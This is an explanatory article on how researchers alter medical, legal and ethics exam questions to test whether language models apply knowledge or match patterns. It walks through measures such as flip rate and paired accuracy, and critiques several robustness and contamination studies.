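# Language models' accuracy on altered medical, legal and ethics exam questions

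## How exam questions are altered and how the results are scored

Large language models are programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text, called training data, and use those patterns to generate new text. Since 2022, researchers have tested them on the exams that doctors and lawyers must pass before they may practise, and recent models often answer more than 90% of the questions correctly. An examining board infers from such a score that a human candidate can apply professional knowledge to a case. A model, however, may have chosen the right option because the question resembled others in its training data. Researchers alter the questions and check which answers change to try to tell whether a model is applying knowledge or relying on that resemblance.

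Most of these questions have a stem, which describes a case and asks a question about it, followed by usually four or five options. Normally one option is correct, and the wrong ones are called distractors.

### The exams and current scores

A standard medical test for models is MedQA, a public set of questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination. On the leaderboard of Vals AI's *MedQA* page, which the testing company last updated in April 2026, OpenAI's o1 stands first with 96.52%, just ahead of GPT 5.1 with 96.38%. GPT 3.5, from the family behind the first ChatGPT, has 58.47% on the same list. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models, on the ground that almost all of them score above 95%. (That is a slight exaggeration, since its own list has Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 92.06%.)

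Results are similar on national exams outside the United States. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2026) tested four models released in 2025 on 793 questions from the 2019 and 2025 Japanese medical licensing exams. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 97.2% correctly, GPT-5 96.3%, Claude Opus 4.1 96.1% and Grok-4 95.6%. The differences were not statistically significant.

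All four models worked through the questions before answering. Chain-of-thought prompting means instructing a model to write out intermediate steps before its final answer. Reasoning models do this without being told to, either by default or in a mode that the user switches on. The extra steps help somewhat on exams. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 95.88% on the Vals AI list with its thinking mode on and 93.16% with it off.

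In law the main test is the Multistate Bar Examination (MBE), which has 200 multiple-choice questions and takes six hours. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE, 2026), which writes the exam, says its purpose is to assess how well a candidate can apply legal principles and legal reasoning to given fact patterns. The NextGen exam is replacing it in stages, but 44 US jurisdictions still used the MBE in July 2026. In *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (Bommarito and Katz, 2022), GPT-3.5 scored 50.3% on a complete practice exam, where guessing would yield 25% and the average student gets 68%. *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on Legal Reasoning* (Descrybe, 2026) tested newer models on 200 official practice questions and reported 93.5% for ChatGPT 5.2, 92.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 88.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. Descrybe sells a rival product, so it had no motive to overstate the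 general models' scores.

NCBE's *The Multistate Professional Responsibility Examination (MPRE)* describes an exam of 60 multiple-choice questions on lawyers' conduct, including client confidentiality, which every US state except Wisconsin uses. LegalOn's *Generative AI Passes the Legal Ethics Exam* reports a 2023 trial of GPT-4 and Claude 2 on 500 sample questions in the style of that exam. In *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), five graders marked written papers from an Indian exam for advocates. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 72.0 on advocacy and ethics, against 72.4 for the human scripts, but scored well below them on practice and procedure, at 68.4 against 81.6.

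### Why a high score is not enough

One MedQA question describes a 27-year-old woman with chronic bronchitis and a genetic disease involving a mutated chloride transporter. The test-taker must choose the statement most likely to be true of the vitamin deficiency that may follow. A doctor can infer that she has cystic fibrosis, which impairs the absorption of fat and, with it, vitamin K. Blood clots slowly without vitamin K, so the correct option is the one about a prolonged prothrombin time (PT), a measure of clotting. A model may reason the same way, or it may rely on an association between cystic fibrosis, vitamins and a prolonged PT that it learned from exam-preparation text, without using the rest of the case. Both methods lead to the correct option, and the score depends only on the option chosen.

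The second route is pattern matching, which means choosing an answer because the question resembles familiar ones, without using the facts that decide it. Applying a duty means giving the answer that a professional rule requires on the stated facts, and changing that answer if and only if a decisive fact changes. A fact is decisive if changing it changes the correct answer under the governing medical, legal or ethical rule. Exam writers know that candidates look for shortcuts. Bommarito and Katz point out that MBE stems mix critical facts with details that serve only to distract. But exam writers had human candidates in mind, who cannot have read nearly every practice question in print.

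A model can also score well because its training data contains the test questions or near copies of them, a problem called contamination. MedQA has been public since 2020, and both Vals AI and Descrybe acknowledge that models may have been trained on their test questions. Liu and colleagues could partly check for contamination because the Japanese health ministry released the 2025 questions and answers on 28 April 2025, after the training data of all four models ended. No model did significantly better or worse on that exam than on the 2019 one. This is fairly good evidence that the models were not recalling those particular answers from training. It doesn't rule out broader pattern matching, because a new exam from the same examiners resembles the old ones.

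Exam scores partly predict how well models do professional work. Han, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LegalScope*, scored 28 model groups on 861 law-exam questions and on 276 prompts that they built from real Chinese judgments. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.817, where 1 would be a perfect match. In medicine, Kim and Yoon (2025) found a weaker rank correlation of 0.59 between benchmark scores and clinical performance, across 85 models and 168 studies. Individual models can depart widely from the trend. In *LegalScope*, Gemini 3 Flash beat GPT-5.5 Medium on the exam questions by 84.6 to 79.7 but lost on the real cases by 73.6 to 91.0. That reversal is uncertain because a GPT-5.5 model did the marking, and two lawyers who marked ten of the case prompts put Gemini ahead, 82.5 to 79.6. A correlation across models shows which ones tend to do well, but researchers have to change the questions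 to learn how any one model arrives at its answers.

### One question and its edits

Suppose an ethics exam contains this question.

> A 34-year-old woman consults a lawyer about the penalties for murder. After he agrees to represent her, she tells him in private that last month she killed her business partner, Daniel Roth. The lawyer has good reason to believe her. She forbids him to tell anyone. The state has adopted the ABA Model Rules without changes. May the lawyer tell the police?
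>
> A. Yes, because the client has admitted a serious crime.
> B. Yes, because telling the police is necessary to prevent a reasonably certain death.
> C. No, because the client has not consented and no exception applies.
> D. No, because a lawyer may never reveal a client's confidences.

The American Bar Association (ABA) Model Rules are a template for the conduct rules that states adopt. Under *Rule 1.6*, a lawyer must keep confidential anything connected with representing a client, except with the client's informed consent, where the work itself implies permission, or where one of seven listed exceptions applies. The first exception allows disclosure that the lawyer reasonably believes necessary "to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm". The others cover matters such as financial fraud, court orders and the lawyer's own defence. Because Roth is already dead, the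 first exception does not apply. None of the others fits either, so the answer is C.

Changing "last month she killed" to "tonight she will kill" changes the answer to B, even though the rest of the question, including the four options, stays the same. The two versions form a minimal pair because they differ only in the fact under test.

The table runs the same question through the main kinds of edit that researchers use.

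| Edit | What changes | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Daniel Roth becomes Samuel Whitlock | C |
| Number | The client is 61 instead of 34 | C |
| Wording | "she killed her business partner" becomes "her business partner died by her hand" | C |
| Option order | The text of C moves to the top of the list | Same text, now lettered A |
| Extra distractor | A fifth option: "Yes, because the victim's family has a right to know" | C |
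| Missing correct option | "None of the other answers" replaces the text of C | "None of the other answers" |
| Decisive fact | "last month she killed" becomes "tonight she will kill" | B |

The first five edits leave the correct answer unchanged (answer-preserving), while the last two make a different answer correct (answer-changing). *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for criminal cases, between changes that should alter a legal decision and changes that should not.

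The missing-option edit doesn't quite fit its class, because it changes which option is correct but not the lawyer's duty. Only the decisive-fact edit changes what the lawyer may do. A model that chooses D after the missing-option edit gets the verdict right ("no") but the reason wrong, which is a different mistake from thinking that the lawyer may go to the police.

That edit has to be worded carefully because the exception uses the word "may". The American Bar Association's *Excerpts from the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct for Lawyers* explains that rules with "may" let the lawyer decide, with no discipline for choosing not to act. In the planned-killing version, the lawyer is therefore free to speak or keep silent. If the question were "Must the lawyer tell the police?", the answer under the Model Rules would be "no" for both versions and the edit would test nothing. In North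 Dakota, however, *Rule 1.6 Confidentiality of Information* (North Dakota Courts, 2016) requires a lawyer to reveal what is necessary to prevent a reasonably certain death. Illinois also makes disclosure mandatory, as the Illinois State Bar Association's *Professional Conduct Advisory Opinion* notes, although the threshold of danger is the same as in the Model Rules. A question that leaves out the governing rule may therefore have two defensible answers, and a model could lose marks for applying another state's law.

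The threat must also be serious enough. The Illinois opinion calls the question "intensely fact sensitive" and treats harm as reasonably certain if it is immediate or if there is a present and substantial threat of it. If the client only muttered that she could kill her partner, the answer would be open to argument, so the exam question includes the word "tonight" and a sentence giving the lawyer good reason to believe her.

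Under Rule 1.6, the lawyer's freedom to reveal the crime depends on whether disclosure can still prevent the harm. A model could answer both versions in the pair correctly by checking only whether the crime is past or future. That shortcut would fail on an example in the official comment on the rule, quoted by the Oregon State Bar, in which a client has accidentally released toxic waste into a town's water supply. The act is in the past, but the lawyer may reveal it if people who drink the water still face a grave illness that disclosure could help prevent. One minimal pair can therefore catch a model that ignores the facts altogether, but it takes several pairs with different surface features to catch one that uses a crude substitute for the rule.

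The original version is an especially weak test on its own. *TenetBench* (2026), a Russian-language benchmark, checks whether models' answers conflict with clauses of professional ethics codes. Where the clause protected confidential information, 61.1% of answers were free of conflict, compared with 27.9% across the other eight areas of duty. *TenetBench* attributes the gap to general safety training, which teaches models to protect privacy whatever the profession. This explanation is plausible, though it is inferred from the pattern of scores. If it is right, a model can answer "no" to the question about Roth because of that training, without applying Rule 1.6. The version with the planned killing is a better test because the training and the rule lead to different answers.

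### The measures

Suppose a test has *n* original questions and one altered version of each. Write *a* for the model's answer to an original and *a′* for its answer to the altered version, *c* and *c′* for the correct answers, and *A* and *A′* for the model's accuracy on the two sets. Four measures then cover most of what studies report:

- accuracy drop, in percentage points = *A* − *A′*
- relative accuracy drop = (*A* − *A′*) / *A*
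- flip rate = (number of questions where *a′* ≠ *a*) / *n*
- paired accuracy = (number of pairs where *a* = *c* and *a′* = *c′*) / *n*

When a study reorders the options, it has to compare the model's answers by their text rather than their letters. Otherwise, a model that picks the same answer both times would be counted as having changed it.

Three hypothetical models illustrate how the measures work. Each correctly answers 90 of 100 original four-option questions. The "repeater" keeps its original answer after any edit. The "switcher" picks at random among the other three options after any edit. The "reader" usually answers according to the facts in the question but makes some mistakes. In this example, the edit that changes the correct answer alters a decisive fact and leaves the options unchanged.

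| Model | Edit | Original accuracy | Altered accuracy | Drop (points) | Relative drop | Flip rate | Paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeater | Answer-preserving | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Repeater | Answer-changing | 90% | 3% | 87 | 96.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Switcher | Answer-preserving | 90% | 3% | 87 | 96.7% | 100% | 0% |
| Switcher | Answer-changing | 90% | 32% | 58 | 64.4% | 100% | 30% |
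| Reader | Answer-preserving | 90% | 88% | 2 | 2.2% | 6% | 87% |
| Reader | Answer-changing | 90% | 84% | 6 | 6.7% | 88% | 80% |

On answer-preserving edits, the repeater looks better than the reader because its accuracy never drops and its answers never change. A researcher who ran only that kind of test would call it the most robust of the three. On answer-changing edits, its paired accuracy is necessarily zero, because it gives the same answer to both versions and the correct answers differ. It gets 3% of the altered questions right only because, for a few of the ten originals it got wrong, the same answer happens to be correct after the edit. In the Roth example, the repeater answers C to every version, and only the version with the planned killing shows that it is ignoring the edits.

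The switcher shows that answer-changing edits are also not enough on their own. Its flip rate where the answer ought to change is 100%, higher than the reader's 88%, because it changes its answer after every edit. It would rank first in a study that counted any changed answer as a success, as one of the measures in Chen and colleagues does. It does not rank first on paired accuracy, which counts a changed answer only if it is also correct.

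The accuracy drop is the easiest figure to report, but it hides the most because it is the number of questions lost minus the number gained. The reader's drop of 2 points on answer-preserving edits comes from three questions that it got right only in the original and one that it got right only after the edit. A model that lost fifteen and gained fifteen would show no drop. The flip rate counts all of these changes, as well as moves from one wrong answer to another, of which the reader made two. Some flips would happen without an edit, because many models choose their words partly at random. A careful study therefore asks the model the unaltered question more than once and uses the flip rate between those runs as its baseline.

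A drop in accuracy can give a different impression when it is reported in percentage points than when it is reported relative to the original score. Falls from 90% to 80% and from 50% to 40% are both 10 points, but the relative drops are 11.1% and 20%. The relative figure makes weak models look more fragile. The figure in points can make them look less fragile, because a model that starts at 50% on four-option questions can lose only 25 points before it is doing no better than guessing.

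Paired accuracy cannot be calculated from the average scores on the original and altered questions alone. If a model answers 90% of the originals and 84% of the altered versions correctly, its paired accuracy could be anywhere from 74%, if its errors on the two versions fall on different pairs, to 84%, if they overlap as much as possible.

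## Rewording questions and changing names or numbers

A drop in accuracy after a paraphrase, a new name or an irrelevant change to a number suggests that the model relied on the familiar wording, but only if the edit preserved the answer and made the question no harder. Several of the studies below may not meet both conditions.

### Rewording law and ethics questions

The largest reported drops in law and ethics come from *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026). The study took 100 questions in six subjects from MMLU, a public collection of multiple-choice questions covering 57 academic and professional subjects. GPT-4o rewrote each question twice, once as a paraphrase in entirely different wording and once as an indirect version that described key people or things by an associated property or event instead of naming them. In the Roth question, for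 example, "the ABA Model Rules" might become "the national lawyers' association's template for conduct rules". Six models answered all three versions at temperature 0, the setting that makes their output least random.

| Model | Original | Paraphrased | Indirect | Drop, original to indirect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 67.7% | 59.4% | −0.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9% | 46.9% | 49.0% | 3.9 |
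| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 33.3% | 26.0% | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 57.3% | 61.5% | 6.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.1% | 63.5% | 62.5% | 14.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3% | 69.8% | 68.8% | 14.6 |
| Average | 61.5% | 56.4% | 54.5% | 7.0 |

The drop averaged 7.0 points but varied widely by subject. Accuracy on the indirect versions fell by 2.1 points in US history, 5.1 in mathematics, 8.3 in biology, 13.5 in computer science, and 19.8 in both law and ethics. The law questions come from MMLU's professional law set, and the ethics questions from a set called Moral Scenarios, which asks whether everyday conduct is wrong by ordinary American standards and does not test any professional code.

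The 19.8-point drops in law and ethics are each based on about 16 questions. The percentages are consistent with six models answering 16 questions per subject, or 96 answers, with the number correct falling from 61 to 42 in law and from 59 to 40 in ethics. A single bad rewrite could cause all six models to be marked wrong, so the 96 answers are not independent. Four or five bad rewrites in each subject could produce the whole drop, and Reddy and Karmakar describe no human check that the original answers were still correct after GPT-4o rewrote the questions.

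The 7.0-point average drop is also uncertain, because the original scores average 61.5% across models but 66.0% across subjects, and both averages should describe the same answers. Accuracy on the indirect versions is 54.5% in both cases, so the drop is either 7.0 or 11.5 points. The mismatch seems to come from the two OpenAI models, because GPT-4o's 58.8% and GPT-4o-mini's 52.9% don't match any whole number of correct answers out of 96, while the other four models' scores do. If the subject figures are right, these two models together answered about 69% of the original questions correctly, and their accuracy fell by about 15 points on the indirect versions. In that case, GPT-4o's apparent lack of a drop is probably an error.

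Reddy and Karmakar take the drops in accuracy as evidence that the questions were in the models' training data, and they support this with two further experiments. In the first, they searched the web for 513 other MMLU questions, nine per subject. They classed 13.8% of the questions as contaminated, meaning that the search results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. In the abstract, they describe law and ethics as the most heavily contaminated domains, but their list of the 15 most contaminated subjects includes neither professional law nor Moral Scenarios. The link to law and ethics depends on related subjects, such as accounting and philosophy. Science and technology had the highest contamination rate of any category, at 18.1%, yet accuracy fell much less in mathematics and biology than in law.

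In the other experiment, Reddy and Karmakar tested memory directly by hiding either a wrong option or one word of the stem and asking each model to fill the gap. On average, 72.5% of the questions met their threshold for memorisation. The models restored the missing word 47.4% of the time, far above the rate for picking words at random, but that is a weak comparison because anyone who reads English can guess many missing words from context. The models also reproduced a hidden wrong option word for word 14.2% of the time. This is better evidence and suggests that they had seen some MMLU questions before, but it does not show that memory caused the drops in law and ethics.

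The indirect versions may be harder because a model has to work out what each description refers to before answering. That extra step could lower accuracy even on a question the model had never seen. The paraphrases don't add this step, and accuracy on them fell by an average of 5.1 points.

### Changing the tone of medical questions

Changing the tone of medical questions can change many individual answers while barely affecting average accuracy. In *Green Shielding*, Li, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1-mini 949 diagnosis questions from MedQA without the answer options, and it got 59.9% right. Adding a sentence that expressed urgency and anxiety lowered the score to 58.7%, and retelling the case in the first person, as a patient would, lowered it to 59.6%. On MedXpertQA, a harder set, the score fell from 19.3% to 18.8% with either edit.

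The anxious sentence nevertheless changed whether the model was right on 13.6% of the MedQA questions. The model went from right to wrong on about 7.4% of all the questions and from wrong to right on about 6.2%, a net loss of 1.2 points. The first-person version changed whether the model was right on 15.2%. Because the model ran at temperature 0.7, some of these changes would have happened without any edit.

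The clinical content affected accuracy far more than the tone did. Accuracy on MedQA fell to 38.0% when Li and colleagues removed the symptom history, and to 51.3% when they removed test results and vital signs. The model was therefore using the facts in some way, but a model that only associates symptoms with diagnoses would also do worse without the symptoms.

Li and colleagues also rewrote 2,697 questions from real patients as neutral clinical descriptions, removing the patients' own guesses, irrelevant details and expressions of fear. Given the rewritten questions, five models listed fewer possible diagnoses, and a larger share of them were plausible. But the models also missed more of the most likely and most dangerous conditions, a trade-off that a single accuracy score would not have shown.

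Tone might carry clinical information, since a patient who sounds frightened may be sicker. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore showed altered cases to physicians as well as to five models in *Sense and Sensitivity*. The physicians and models had to decide whether the patient could manage at home, whether a clinician needed to see them in person, and whether they needed a test, scan or referral. GPT-4o altered the cases by swapping the patient's gender, removing it, or making the description more colourful or more hesitant. The correct answer was the majority view of three physicians on the unaltered case.

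On the unaltered cases, GPT-4o scored 91.7% and the physicians 90.5%. With colourful wording, GPT-4o's score fell by 10.1 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9. Gourabathina and colleagues then kept only the cases where the physicians' majority verdict was the same before and after the edit. Averaged over the four edits, GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points, Llama-3.3-70B 3.5, Qwen2.5-32B 13.0 and MedGemma-27B 1.3. The paper reports an overall loss of 14.2 points for DeepSeek-R1-32B, although the model's losses on the three decisions average 10.9.

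With this filter, rewrites that altered the medical facts are unlikely to explain the whole drop. The filter is less useful for comparing models with doctors, because Gourabathina and colleagues selected the cases on which the physicians' majority had been consistent. The physicians' accuracy predictably held steady, rising by 0.8 points. The researchers also acknowledge that two versions of a case can merit the same yes-or-no answer without being clinically equivalent.

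Rewording questions had little effect on average accuracy in *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (Nam, Fensore and colleagues, 2026). Four small models that accept both images and text graded breast density in mammograms or chose a BI-RADS category, the standard summary of what a scan shows and whether it needs follow-up. Nam and colleagues replaced specialist terms in the questions with general ones, such as "image" for "mammogram". Accuracy changed by between −5.4 and +1.8 points, depending on the model and task. But the rewording changed 5–22% of the BI-RADS answers and 3–38% of the density answers, mostly from one wrong answer to another. The models ran without random sampling, so chance is a less likely explanation for these changes than for those in *Green Shielding*.

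The small change in accuracy is weak evidence that rewording is harmless, because the models were so poor at the task. The best model scored 42.4% on the main set of scans, below the 59.4% that would come from always choosing the most common BI-RADS category. A model that is mostly guessing can change many of its answers without losing much accuracy.

### Padding and typing errors in legal questions

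A law exam presents the facts in a clear order, while a person without a lawyer may bury the important ones, leave some out and describe the rest in lay terms. Lou and Shin argue in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) that exam scores are therefore weak evidence of how well models would help such people. They cite a mock online court experiment in which lay people reported legally relevant details less effectively than lawyers working from the same facts.

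They tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini on 100 four-option questions from LEXam, a collection of law-school exam questions. They distorted the questions in two ways, neither of which used lay wording. One was to add a typing error every two, three or four words. The other was to add sentences about beautiful scenery, either 10 or 30 on each side of the question, or two between each sentence or option and the next.

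Accuracy generally fell under both distortions, and the models' ranking changed. Padding the questions with scenery is very unlikely to change the correct answers, since it adds no law, no numbers and nothing that a reader could mistake for a fact of the case. However, Lou and Shin also removed the line breaks when they padded the questions, so the loss of layout may explain part of the fall. It is less clear that the typing errors preserve the answers. In one example, an instruction to select the statements that "do not apply" becomes "do nt apply", which misspells the word that determines which statements to select.

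Lou and Shin call the experiment a primer and draw no firm conclusions from it. Their prediction that lay wording would lower accuracy more than scenery would is reasonable but untested.

### Changing names

Drug names are more complicated than the victim's name in the Roth question. Gallifant and colleagues swapped brand and generic drug names in medical test questions in *Language Models Are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks* (2024). Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues report in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* (2025) that performance fell by up to 10%, which they treat as a sign of superficial pattern matching.

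At least part of the fall in accuracy has a simpler explanation. The swap preserves the correct answer, but a model that has never learned a particular brand name may get the question wrong even if it can reason well about the drug. A doctor from another country might have the same trouble.

A later test fits this explanation. *TxAgent* (2025) describes an AI system that can use software tools to look up information about drugs. The system scored 93.6% on questions with brand names and 93.7% on the same questions with generic names. Questions that mentioned no drug stayed the same, which would narrow any gap, but the scores differed by only 0.1 percentage points. When descriptions replaced the names, models often failed to identify the drug. TxAgent identified it 60.1% of the time, GPT-4o 55.8% and Llama-3.1-70B 23.6%. TxAgent's questions differ from those in the 2024 paper, so its result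 does not show that newer models in general have overcome the problem.

A name can also carry a fact that matters to the answer. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, started with 203 questions about whether a medical treatment raised, lowered or made no difference to some outcome, each accompanied by reports of the relevant clinical trials. They replaced the treatment's name, in both the question and the reports, with one of four substitutes:

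- an invented word, such as "blirbex"
- an unrelated medical treatment, such as penicillin
- an everyday object, such as a bowling ball
- a poison or illegal drug, such as mustard gas or heroin

The original answer is still correct when the question uses the invented word "blirbex", because the trial reports are the only source of information about it. The nine models mostly followed the reports. This is evidence against the crudest kind of pattern matching, since no model can have learned to associate blirbex with a disease.

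The models mostly followed the reports about mustard gas, even though a careful reader would suspect that something was wrong with them. Even with a prompt that encouraged scepticism, no model's rate of answering "uncertain" rose by more than 13 percentage points on average, and up to 80% of the written reasoning about toxic substances showed no sign of doubt.

A low flip rate is therefore good for blirbex and arguably bad for mustard gas, though both edits only replace a name. The mustard gas case is debatable because the question asks for a conclusion "given these studies", and a model that takes this literally has a reason to keep its answer. Mo and colleagues do not claim to know how models should respond in every such case. Anyone who uses name changes to test robustness first needs to establish that neither the governing rule nor ordinary background knowledge makes the name matter.

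### Changing numbers

The best-known test of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024), which turned school mathematics problems into templates and filled them with new names and values. A few earlier papers had also changed the numbers. Models tend to do worse on the new versions, but *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a lower score does not show whether the errors are in logic or arithmetic. *SMART* (2025) scored several parts of problem-solving separately and found that changing the numbers lowered arithmetic scores the most for both GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

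Thresholds in many professional rules further complicate these changes. For example, US prescribing information rules out metformin, a diabetes drug, for patients whose estimated kidney filtration rate is below 30. If a question asks whether this rule forbids the drug, changing the patient's rate from 95 to 50 does not affect the answer, because both values are above the threshold. Changing it from 32 to 28 reverses the answer, although the change is much smaller. A model that ignored the rate could answer both versions correctly in the first case but not in the second.

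A model can also read a number correctly and still put it on the wrong side of a threshold. *From Scores to Steps* (2025), which classifies errors in medical calculations, has a category for this mistake. Misreading a number, misjudging a threshold and miscalculating can all lead to the same wrong option.

Few tests change a dose or a laboratory value in a medical exam question. Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?*, observe that studies of robustness in medicine rarely examine numbers. Their own test concerns wording more than numbers, since it keeps patients' vital signs the same and changes the record from a structured list to text in the style of real clinical notes. GPT-5's accuracy at finding a single value was 100% with the list and 98.75% with the notes. Its accuracy fell more on comparing values, from 86.7% to 72.2%,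 and on counting how many values met a condition, from 78.6% to 62.2%. In further tests, Nguyen and colleagues traced much of the difficulty to abbreviations and missing units.

Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Reasoners or Translators?*, using SARA, a public set of short cases under the US tax code. Some questions ask whether a statement about a case is true, and others ask for the exact tax owed. They gave the models the relevant statutes. They paraphrased one group of cases but kept the numbers the same. In others, they raised or lowered the numbers by up to 30% and recalculated the tax with a program that encodes the rules.

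| Model | Paraphrased, true or false | Numbers changed, true or false | Numbers changed, exact tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90 → 90 | 98 → 85 | 80 → 76 |
| GPT-5.1 | 92 → 89 | 97 → 85 | 82 → 72 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92 → 89 | 99 → 86 | 81 → 74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90 → 90 | 98 → 84 | 70 → 61 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89 → 86 | 80 → 82 | 42 → 38 |
| GPT-4o | 85 → 86 | 80 → 80 | 10 → 10 |

Paraphrasing made little difference, in contrast to the law result from Reddy and Karmakar. The paraphrased set had 172 cases, compared with their 16 questions, so a few bad rewrites should affect its results less. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more, at least for the stronger models.

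Kordjamshidi and colleagues attribute the drops largely to contamination. They asked models to pick out the original wording of SARA cases from a list of close paraphrases. After a correction for guessing, Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 90%, while GPT-4.1 scored between 31% and 37%. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the true-or-false questions did not fall when the numbers changed, which fits their explanation. But it was 19 points below Gemini 3 Pro's on the original questions and was still lower on the altered ones.

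Accuracy on the true-or-false questions may also have dropped for a reason unrelated to memory. Each false statement in the new questions gives a tax figure only about 1–5% away from the correct one, so a small arithmetic error can lead to a wrong answer. If the original questions used larger errors, the new ones were harder. The exact-tax questions avoid this problem, and the four strongest models in the table lost less on them, between 4 and 10 points.

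The study also mixes the two kinds of number change. A 30% change in income may move a taxpayer into a different bracket, or it may only change the amount taxed at the same rate. The reported scores combine these cases, so they cannot show whether models failed to notice that a different rule now applied. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) uses 91 cases from the same collection, but it tests whether models notice missing numbers or contradictory facts, so it does not answer this question.

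Kordjamshidi and colleagues also tested GPT-5 in a setup where it only translated each case into a formal language and a separate program applied the tax rules. This setup scored 95% on the true-or-false questions both before and after the numbers changed. It had an advantage because the program used the same coded rules that produced the answer key. Even so, GPT-5 could evidently extract the new amounts from the text, which suggests that most of its errors when it applied the rules itself came from choosing the rule or doing the calculation.

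## Reordering, adding and removing answer options

Editing the answer options doesn't change the stem, which contains the facts of the case. In the Roth question, the correct answer is that the lawyer may not tell the police, whether that option is first or last and whether there is one distractor or four. A model that works out the answer from the facts should choose the same one when researchers reorder the options. Results are harder to interpret when researchers add or remove options, because this also changes the chance of guessing correctly.

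### The order of the options

Position bias is a tendency to choose an option because of its place in the list. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested for it in two versions of MedGemma, Google's family of medical models, with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters. They used 4,183 questions from MedMCQA, a public collection drawn from Indian medical entrance exams. With the options in their original order, the smaller model chose A 45.9% of the time, although A was correct only 32.2% of the time. When three solved examples preceded each question, it chose A 76% of the time.

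In one question, the model had to identify which of four arteries in the nose is not a branch of the external carotid. The correct answer, the anterior ethmoidal artery, was option B, and the model chose B. After the options were shuffled, the correct answer was option A, but the model still chose B, which was now a different artery.

Sadanandan and Behzadan reordered every question's answer options in four ways. Their main flip rate, 59.1%, is the average across the four, and the results appear to come from the smaller model only.

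| Reordering | Accuracy | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6% | – |
| Random shuffle | 27.3% | 57.8% |
| Every option moves one place | 20.2% | 72.9% |
| Every option moves two places | 21.9% | 69.7% |
| Only the distractors swap places | 47.6% | 36.1% |

The accuracy figures are hard to believe. Two are below the 25% expected from guessing, and they conflict with another experiment in the same paper. In that experiment, the same model answered 1,000 of the questions in four different orders and averaged 45.1%, with little variation between orders.

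A marking error would explain the clash. Suppose the model picked the correct text in about 45% of the reordered questions and split its mistakes evenly among the other three options. If the marking still used the original letters, the model would appear to score about 18% when every option had moved and 25% after a random shuffle. Its score would barely change when only the distractors had moved. The reported figures are close to this pattern. If the flip rate was also based on letters, it would be too high. The paper mentions no such error, so this is a guess, but the possibility makes 59.1% unsafe to quote. The preference for option A is better supported because it comes from the unaltered questions.

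Some of the bias seems to arise when the model writes out its answer. Sadanandan and Behzadan also tested the model without that step, taking whichever of the four letters it rated most probable as its answer. Accuracy rose to 51.8%, and the model chose each letter about as often as it was correct.

Five much larger models, all from 2024, each averaged above 80% on a shuffled physics exam in radiation oncology, the treatment of cancer with radiation. In *A recent evaluation on the performance of LLMs on radiation oncology physics*, Wang, Holmes and colleagues (2025) shuffled the answer options of the 100-question exam five times and gave every version to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, the largest Llama 3.1, GPT-4o and o1-preview.

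Wang and colleagues report no score for the original order, so the accuracy drop can't be calculated from their results. The average scores still limit how much the order can have mattered, because a model can only change its answer between two versions of a question if it gets at least one of them wrong. GPT-4o scored about 90%, so it got about 10% of each version wrong and can have changed its answer on at most 20% of the questions, on average. For o1-preview, which scored 94%, the limit is 12%. Some of those changes would come from random variation between runs. Position probably matters most when a model has little other basis for choosing an answer, which would explain why it had a much larger effect on a small model scoring below 50%, though the two exams also differ.

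### Adding options

More options make a question harder even for a model that reads it perfectly well, because lucky guesses become rarer. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *K* of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest. With *n* options,

- accuracy = *K* + (1 − *K*) / *n*

A model that guesses at random scores 50% with two options and 20% with five, a drop of 30 points. For any other model, *K* is twice its accuracy on two options, minus one, and the formula then predicts its accuracy on five.

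*CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) provides the data for this calculation. It reduced MedQA questions to the correct option and one randomly chosen distractor, then put the other distractors back one at a time. Seventeen models answered without writing out any reasoning. The predictions below are calculated from each two-option score.

| Options | Average of 17 models | Predicted from chance | GPT-5.2 | Predicted from chance |
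|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.6% | – | 95.5% | – |
| 3 | 67.5% | 68.8% | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| 4 | 62.0% | 64.9% | 92.2% | 93.3% |
| 5 | 57.4% | 62.6% | 90.5% | 92.8% |

Average accuracy fell by 19.2 percentage points when the number of answer options rose from two to five. Chance alone predicts a fall of 14.0 points, 73% of the total. GPT-5.2 lost 5.0 points, of which chance predicts 2.7. The remaining 2.3 points amount to about nine of its 400 questions, too few to support a firm conclusion.

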